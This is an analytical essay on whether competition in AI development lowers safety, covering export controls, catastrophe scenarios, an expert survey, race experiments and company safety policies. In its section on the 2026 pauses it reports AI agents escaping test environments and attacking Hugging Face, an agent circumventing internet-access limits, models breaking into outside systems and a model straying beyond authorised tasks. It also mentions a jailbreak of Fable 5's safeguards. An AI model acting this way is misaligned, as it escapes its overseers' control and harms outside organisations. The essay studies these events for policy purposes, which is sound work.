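Rivalry with China does not always outweigh the US government's other concerns. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

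Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

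NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics complained the suspension gave Chinese developers time to catch up. The administration accepted that risk for nearly three weeks. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the administration also asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first, and that OpenAI complied.

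Still, the suspension was an unusual brake, because the order named foreigners and so concerned who might obtain the models' capabilities more than whether the models were safe for anyone to use. It restricted access to existing models without forbidding Anthropic to train better ones, although locking out foreign employees could have slowed that work. It also applied only to Anthropic, through a private letter, whereas a common rule would have bound its competitors too. Two days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

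On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Such rules could ease the collective action problem among American companies, because each would know its domestic competitors faced the same delay. They could also serve the industry by replacing the state laws it had been fighting. The call alone doesn't show which of these mattered more to OpenAI.

Three days later Sam Altman was among those who backed a coordinated slowdown, and Trump answered by pointing to China. Company leaders were asking for restraint and the president resisted, which is hard to reconcile with the view that officials cite China simply because AI companies want them to. Perhaps the executives expected a refusal and so risked little by asking. But the exchange suggests that a government may keep using the argument even when the leading companies stop asking for its protection.

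### Which links hold up

American officials have repeatedly cited China when opposing regulation, and both governments have restricted the chip trade because they distrust each other. Both points are established. The chip controls probably strengthened Beijing's drive for its own supply of chips. It is still conjecture that state support keeps AI spending higher than markets alone would allow, that the controls have made Chinese AI stronger overall, and that disputes over copied models push China towards independence.

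The evidence better supports the narrower claim that rivalry between states makes it harder to adopt rules that would bind competing companies than the claim that state rivalry and market competition keep accelerating each other. Rivalry can also hold companies back. Beijing's refusal of American chips probably slowed its own developers, at least for a time, and an American model was briefly taken off the market because Washington feared foreign access. The argument in five steps needs only the narrower claim, since its fourth premise is that there is no common rule.

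## How could a race lead to catastrophe?

If the AI race amplifies other risks, it can cause a catastrophe only by making some other harm more likely, such as a war or an accident with a powerful system. Many of these dangers would exist even if a single careful organisation were building AI, so the race is responsible only for the risk it adds.

### Using a system before anyone understands it

Developers cannot fully predict how a new model will behave. Hurry could turn this ordinary problem into a disaster as follows:

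1. A company trains a model with a dangerous ability or tendency that its first tests miss.
2. Further testing would take months, and the company expects a rival to release a similar model sooner.
3. The company releases the model or puts it to work internally.
4. The problem appears once the model is in wide use, and the damage is too large or too fast to undo.

Even a company without rivals could miss a dangerous tendency, but competition makes this more likely because companies that keep looking may lose ground. Competition also affects who builds the most advanced models, because careful developers who slow down may fall behind reckless ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 but adopted a profit-making structure in 2019 to raise the money to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found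 Anthropic, which later decided that it had to sell products too.

When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today." Within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. Another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". That advice is reasonable for a chatbot's rudeness, which a company can correct after launch, but not for a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A company in a hurry may not know which kind of fault it is leaving for later.

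Older industries show that competitive pressure can kill people. Ford, losing customers to foreign carmakers, planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out a more fuel-efficient aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. Aviation already had strict safety rules, so regulation does not always remove the pressure. But neither disaster came close to threatening a whole society. Whether a rushed AI model could do so depends on its capabilities, which cannot be inferred from these examples.

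A model may be dangerous before its release if the company uses it to develop better AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a thought experiment in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher work at 100 times human speed and make decades of progress in a few months. It leaves out the shortages of hardware and electricity that Arbel and Tokson expect to slow such a process. But a company with even a much weaker system would have a strong reason to use it internally first, so safety tests just before public release would come too late. If its rivals were doing the same, the company would lose part of its lead by having people check each step.

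### Handing military decisions to AI

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how two armed forces might start a war by accident. Officers first ask AI systems for advice, and the advice is good. New weapons then shorten the time available to respond to an attack, so each side lets its systems retaliate without human approval. One system wrongly detects an attack and retaliates. The other side's systems respond, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

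The officers in the story know about this danger and would prefer everyone to automate less, but they don't trust their enemies to hold back. They are in an assurance game, like the careful company that expects its rival to rush.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to treat the report as real, but he judged it to be a false alarm and was right. An arms race in military AI gives governments a reason to remove people like Petrov from the decision, because the time a person takes to question a warning would delay the response to a real attack.

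Automated systems can also make each other's mistakes worse. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and erased about $1 trillion of the value of American shares in minutes. Prices rebounded within half an hour, but a missile strike set off by a similar chain of reactions could not be undone.

Some governments have already automated parts of warfare. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing a system that would block cyberattacks automatically and might later be able to strike back without human involvement. In Libya in 2020, drones probably attacked retreating soldiers without human oversight. Letting a machine order a nuclear strike would be a much bigger step, and every government has an obvious reason not to take it.

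*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests why leaders might accept such risks. Suppose they believe that more autonomous weapons bring a 10% chance of human extinction, but that without them they have a 99% chance of losing a war. If the weapons removed the risk of defeat, the leaders would use them unless they thought extinction was at least 9.9 times as bad as defeat. If the enemy makes the same choice and the two risks are independent, the chance of extinction rises to 19%, and neither side gains an advantage.

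The example depends heavily on defeat being almost certain. If keeping people in charge meant only a 20% chance of defeat, the leaders would refuse the weapons as long as they thought extinction was more than twice as bad as losing. For a country with a secure nuclear arsenal, the chance of defeat may well be closer to 20% than to near certainty.

Autonomous weapons could also make wars easier to start, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may face less opposition at home. This danger would exist without a race, although a race might spread the weapons sooner.

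### War over a rival's lead

The race could cause a war even if every AI system worked safely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps how six kinds of catastrophe might develop. In the geopolitical case, an AI race increases tension between countries, which leads to war. Almost anything could start the war, since small incidents can escalate quickly when relations are already bad.

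Chin calls this a second-order risk because the harm comes from the competition to develop AI, not from anything an AI system does. Testing models more carefully would therefore do little to prevent it. Chin thinks governments would have to reduce the risk mainly by managing their relations with each other.

Chin only sketches this pathway, without assigning it a probability or severity, and a theory in which any event can start the war is hard to test. Katzke and Futerman describe a more specific mechanism, preventive attack, in which a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may want to strike while it still can. Chin draws a comparison with the Cold War, when superpower rivalry worsened wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan. But those wars also had local causes, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly.

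The race would add to existing disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, by giving a government another motive for war. The government might also believe it has a deadline to act, even if Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence implies that no such deadline exists.

### Losing influence without an accident

Competition might also do its damage slowly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Pay for work has made up around 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can protest or refuse orders. If AI could do all this work, people might gradually lose their influence:

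1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, including many management decisions.
2. Companies that insist on close human oversight become slower and more expensive than their rivals. Some fail and others give up the oversight.
3. Governments also hand over work to AI, partly because they fear falling behind other states.
4. People earn a smaller share of income, and states get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from citizens' work.
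5. Companies and governments have less reason to serve people, who have less power to make them.

In a milder version of this future, people are richer than today but have little say over where society is going. In a more extreme one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

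An obvious remedy is to tax AI profits and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff their own government, and AI might take over these roles.

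People could also vote for laws that keep humans in charge. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion against such laws. Tobacco companies did the same, yet many countries eventually restricted smoking. With AI, voters might no longer have enough power to act by the time they noticed the problem.

Competition may affect which AI systems spread as well as how many. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares a system that never breaks the law with one that only tries not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so a company using it may do better. This advantage would shrink or disappear if the authorities usually caught offenders and punished them heavily.

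Much of this competition is between companies that use AI rather than those that build the most advanced models. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI may not care which developer is ahead. Even if one company had a monopoly on advanced AI, its customers would still compete to adopt it. Some adoption does not depend on competition. Officials may want AI because it is efficient and doesn't challenge their authority, and lonely people may want it for companionship. The race between developers mainly speeds up the change and leaves less time to adapt, while rivalry between states makes it harder for any one country to opt out.

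### What 272 experts expected

These accounts describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is. The best-known attempt to quantify the danger from competition is the survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. The survey used the Delphi method, which lets experts revise their answers over several rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which were held in September, October and November 2025.

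The survey covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in "competitive dynamics". For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy, so an outcome could count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

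The experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
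|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Competitive dynamics tied for first in severity with two other risks, but ranked only fourth of these five for the chance of catastrophe. That ranking is not very precise, because the 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% estimate (12.0% to 21.6%) overlaps with those of the other four risks. When all the experts, whatever their field, chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

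Mitigations cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, a larger proportional fall than for dangerous capabilities, weapons or power centralisation. The experts may have thought the race was easier to manage, but the researchers described the mitigations so briefly that each expert could have imagined different policies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the research team, warns that safeguards on AI models alone may not be enough to deal with competition between companies or countries.

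These percentages are averages of what experts believe, and too few AI catastrophes have been observed to check them against a real frequency. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 invitees the researchers could track completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, and those who study a particular risk may be especially worried about it.

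The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records. They report that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments defined catastrophe more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths instead of one million, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects real disagreement.

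### Why competition is an "instrumental risk"

Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", as Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Speeding is dangerous in the same way, because it makes crashes more likely and more severe.

This makes the survey's percentages hard to combine. If a company rushed out a model that helped terrorists build a biological weapon, the deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Adding the three estimates would give a 59% chance of catastrophe. But if the experts had the same catastrophes in mind each time, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%. The researchers did not estimate this combined probability.

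The 16.6% estimate may also leave out some of the harm the race could do. The definition the experts saw described competition as increasing the risk that developers or states release "unsafe and error-prone systems". It did not mention a war over a rival's lead, and loss of human agency was a separate entry in the survey. To find out how much danger the race adds, the researchers would have had to ask the experts how far each other risk would fall if the race stopped.

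## Does competition in fact lower safety?

Models of the AI race show that competition would lower safety if people and companies responded to incentives as the models assume. To find out whether they do, researchers have watched volunteers and language models play simplified races. Companies' promises and actions also provide evidence, including several pauses in 2026 that would not be expected in a simple race to the bottom.

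### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

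Each safe move also took a point off the player's earnings. Two careful players therefore earned 1 point each per round, and two careless players earned 2 each. If only one was careless, that player earned 2.4 points and the careful one earned 0.6.

Unsafe moves raised a player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose unsafe moves half the time ran a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

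These rules imply the following average earnings for players who make the same move every time:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both always unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| Always unsafe against always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Racing was a collective action problem in two of the three groups. In the 10% group it was not, because two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones. A player with a careful rival also had an incentive to rush just once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a single unsafe move won the whole prize at a 10% risk, which raised the average payoff from 59 points to about 99.

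Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe move 58% of the time. The rate was 64% in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. A winner in the 90% group who chose the unsafe move 56% of the time had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and neither came true. Players were no more careful at a 90% maximum than at 60%, and their taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results.

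They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe move were a little more than twice as high if the rival had just made one.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to make another. One likely reason is that players get ahead by making unsafe moves.

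Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations were found after the fact and may not be causal. They also kept the competition the same throughout, so everyone had a rival and wanted the prize. The experiment therefore shows that people will take large risks in a race, but not how many they would have taken without one. Earlier contest experiments did vary the competition. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in them often took more risk when the winner took more of the prize or when they had little chance of winning, although the effect depended on the details.

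A setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a careless AI company also endangers outsiders, which could make it more reckless than the players. But unlike a volunteer playing for a few pounds, a company also has a reputation, lawyers and employees who may object. Han received funding for the study from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

### The same race with language models

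In August 2026 both researchers joined a larger team that gave the game to language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, found very large differences between the models. The table shows how often five models chose the unsafe move. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
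| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Two Claude models were more careful than people on average. Sonnet 5 made unsafe moves in 22% of the first five rounds, and Opus 5 in 33%. Opus 5 made unsafe moves in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest, which is closer to the best strategy given the payoffs than anything people did.

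A model could match the human average without behaving like people. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of 760 players into eleven recurring patterns. People appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and nearly all the Claude games fell into two. People and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose their next move based on what their rival had just done. GPT-5-nano's moves depended more on the gap between the players, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the level of risk.

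The team also ran races with three, four and five players, but only for two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan, adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. These results are weak evidence either way, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

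GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When its instructions described the head of its company as fond of risk, it took more risks when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because most of the leaders were players who had already been reckless.

Instructions mattered far more than position. Describing the executive as very risk-loving instead of very cautious raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models also probably did not always understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence of how companies behave, and a good reason to distrust simulations of the AI race that use language models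 in place of people.

### What companies have put in writing

Company safety policies bear more directly on this question, because developers use them to explain how they would respond to less careful rivals. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined levels of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

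Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that requirement. Anthropic wrote that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

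Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations, both of which concern models that could greatly speed up AI research:

- If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

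Anthropic has made no promise to wait in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation that the argument about the AI race describes. A company in an assurance game might write a policy much like Anthropic's. The first promise also ties caution to the size of the lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Anthropic softened this in April. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. It also sets rules for using the argument that a risky model is acceptable because other companies' models are risky anyway. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument while the risk from the industry is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the decision.

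People who follow the company disagree about how much changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the new version wrote that earlier ones had always allowed the company to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The same person admitted that the policy could easily be taken for a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the same post at LessWrong, another forum, answered that the old policy had read as unconditional and that moving to a conditional one was "of course massive". The commenter has the stronger argument where outsiders are concerned, since rivals and regulators could rely only on what the policy appeared to promise.

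Competition was not the only reason for the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that reaching a capability threshold under the old policy could have led to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold. A promise that discourages a company from admitting danger may be worth replacing even if the company has no rivals, although a company with rivals has more to lose by admitting it.

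Since April 2025, a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. In 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach.

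The condition about overall risk limits OpenAI less than it seems to. If a rival has already released a dangerous system with few safeguards, one more such system might add little to the overall risk, and every later company could reason the same way. The promise to stay more protective is a firmer limit if outsiders can compare the safeguards.

These documents are good evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, but they don't show that safeguards have become weaker. When Anthropic changed its policy, it said that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and committed to keeping or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. A company may also prefer to blame its competitors when it drops a promise it regrets for other reasons.

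### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. The hold lasted until 28 August. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the company also strengthened the safeguards on its most advanced models.

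According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute. Few published figures show so directly what a developer in a race gives up for safety. A rival without the monitoring could use that compute to build better models, but OpenAI chose to adopt it anyway.

In September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and most other work in which those models could use tools. The Wall Street Journal reported a few days later that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks it was authorised to do.

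The caution lasted into the autumn. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI described pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as part of pacing its development, and accepted that this slows its releases. But it still launched products that month. Its *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a system for cybersecurity work, on 5 November.

Anthropic also had incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said it had stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks.

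Anthropic's next step was different because no incident came before it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would begin training its next frontier model in January instead of November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei denied that any safety or security incident, or credible fear of one, had led to the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would affect customers sooner than a training delay.

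Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of the six to twelve months by which he thinks Chinese models usually trail American ones. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The same article, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's recently listed shares were up 8%. Investors evidently did not punish the company that day, but a share price can rise on a single day for many reasons.

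This record doesn't fit a strict race to the bottom, in which every competitor keeps cutting safety until none is left. Companies gave up training time, compute and a planned release, apparently without a guarantee that their rivals would do the same. But the conclusion of the five-step argument is only that competitors take more risk than they would all choose together, and a company can pause for two weeks and still take that extra risk.

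The pauses also came mostly after something had gone wrong, when the companies had a fault to fix and a second incident would have looked much worse than the first. Stopping may therefore have been in their commercial interest even in a fierce race. Pausing only after an accident gives little protection against one that nobody can undo. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint for its own sake, although by then Amodei and other company leaders had publicly backed a coordinated slowdown, so he could hope that others would follow.

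A company can hold back in some areas while hurrying in others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts an October 2026 exchange between Amodei and one of his critics, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's complaints included deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weaker policy of February and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with costly decisions such as delaying the Mythos model, aggressively filtering biological information, clashing with the US defence department and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

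Both lists may be accurate. Most of Amodei's examples concern who may use Anthropic's models and for what, while much of Calvin's list concerns how fast the company is building the next ones. Gan's model is about speed, so restrictions on use would not change its result.

### What would have happened without rivals?

Whether competition lowered safety depends on what we compare it with. A single company with no rivals would have less reason to hurry but, as Askell and colleagues noted, also less reason to please its customers. The same companies under a common rule might be more careful than either a single company or unregulated competitors. If nobody had been racing, AI might have advanced so slowly that no agent could have attacked anyone in 2026. The same incident might then have occurred in 2030, with better or worse preparation.

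The incidents can support opposite conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested powerful agents in insecure environments because they were in a hurry, or their engineers may have made mistakes that a monopoly under no time pressure would also have made. According to thezvi's account of Calvin's complaints, Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", in a letter that it later partly took back. Even if that explanation were right, it would not explain why nobody had caught the misconfiguration.

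The missing comparison would be easy to make in the laboratory game. Researchers could let some people play alone, with the same moves and the same risk of a setback, and pay them for passing a fixed number of steps. If these players still chose unsafe moves 58% of the time, that would suggest that having a rival had little effect on players' choices. Other groups could play for a smaller prize or against more opponents. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing whether monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown would stop players from copying each other's unsafe moves.

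Researchers cannot run an experiment that makes some companies race and others not, but events sometimes change the competition without warning. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, American developers already had models in preparation. If they cut the remaining tests on those models but not on products that R1 did not threaten, that would be fairly strong evidence that competition was the cause. This comparison requires records of when each model finished training, which tests the company had planned, which it dropped and when it decided to release. Companies publish some test results but seldom disclose which tests they decided not to run.

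The opposite kind of shock, in which a rival suddenly falls behind, occurred in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its best models temporarily. Researchers could in principle check whether other developers used the time for more testing, but the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so a change in OpenAI's behaviour could have come from that request instead of from Anthropic's withdrawal. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a less useful case, because the incidents that led to it also warned its rivals about their own agents.

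Even complete records would cover only a handful of companies and a few major models each year. Safety methods, laws and models also changed over the same period. A company might test for fewer days in 2026 than in 2024 because it had automated its tests, which could be mistaken for a cut in safety. The share of compute used for safety, or the number of known problems still unresolved at release, would be harder to misread.

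Competition may also distort the records. GovAI's point about thresholds applies here, because a company that would fall behind competitors by reporting a danger has a reason to look for it less thoroughly or to understate it. If a close race led every company to do this, the published figures could improve while safety got worse.

Evidence from inside a company can avoid some of these problems, as it did in the Uber case. In an equally thorough inquiry into an AI incident, investigators would ask whether anyone had requested more time to secure the tests, who had refused, and whether a rival's release date had come up. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. They could answer such questions only if that access extended beyond the models to the meetings and messages in which people set deadlines.

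## Can the companies slow down by agreement among themselves?

The leading companies might all gain from agreeing to slow down, but each could also gain by breaking the agreement. No court enforces a voluntary agreement, so it lasts only if every company expects to do worse by breaking it than by keeping it.

### When restraint pays

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when companies that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without government help. In their model, two companies each set a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety research and better preparation raise the level of capability that the world can handle safely. This safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than full speed.

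No disaster can happen while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced company passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's progress. Because α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ, however far above it the companies are. Suppose they start level, exactly at the threshold:

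1. If both race, each company's profit grows at α − β per year.
2. If both keep pace with the threshold, profit grows at only g(α − β), but there is no danger.
3. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to annual growth, at the price of a hazard λ of losing everything.
4. Pacing together pays more than racing together once λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β).

With α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, this cutoff is 0.1 per year, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster in the first year.

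Above the cutoff, both companies would prefer to pace, but they may go on racing. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α of growth, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. If the two are level, slowing down doesn't make the company safer, since the rival alone can push the frontier past the threshold. A company that is ahead can hold the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up, but that short period of safety is worth the lost growth only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

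There are therefore two cutoffs. An invented example shows what happens on either side of them when α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and companies discount future profits at 30% a year. The middle columns give each company's value in years of current profit.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Both race | Both pace | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
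| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, the companies are in an assurance game, so an agreement could help by changing what each expects the other to do. In the top row, no agreement would last. In the bottom row, permanent racing would not last even without an agreement, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.02 and 0.05. Spending on safety research would then make it easier for companies to agree on restraint, as well as reducing the danger directly.

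Whether the companies can agree to slow down also depends on how far they have already gone. If they are well past the threshold, they must wait a long time for safety to catch up, and the danger continues while they wait. If they are far enough past it, they prefer to race. An agreement is therefore easier to reach early, when the danger may still be hard to see.

Real companies don't know where the threshold is or how large the hazard is, as the companies in the model do, and two companies that disagree about the danger may not see themselves as playing the same game. Fudenberg and Koh also leave out the public's losses. Companies that cared about those losses would find it easier to hold back.

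The most profitable agreement for the companies may not be the safest one, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range, two sufficiently patient companies can both earn more by taking long turns at risky development than by pacing. Outsiders would still bear the danger, so they would have reason to care about the terms of the agreement.

### What secrecy does to a promise

One way for two companies to sustain pacing is for each to threaten to race forever if the other exceeds the safe speed. The threat works only if cheating is discovered soon enough.

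AI companies usually have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and has no effect on profits or danger. A company that secretly switches to full speed builds up a lead before the rival can respond, and keeps it because the rival can't go faster than full speed either.

Applied to the example, their formula implies that, at a hazard of 0.15 per year, pacing survives if companies can hide their progress for at most about 22 months. At 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about four months, because restraint is then only slightly better than racing.

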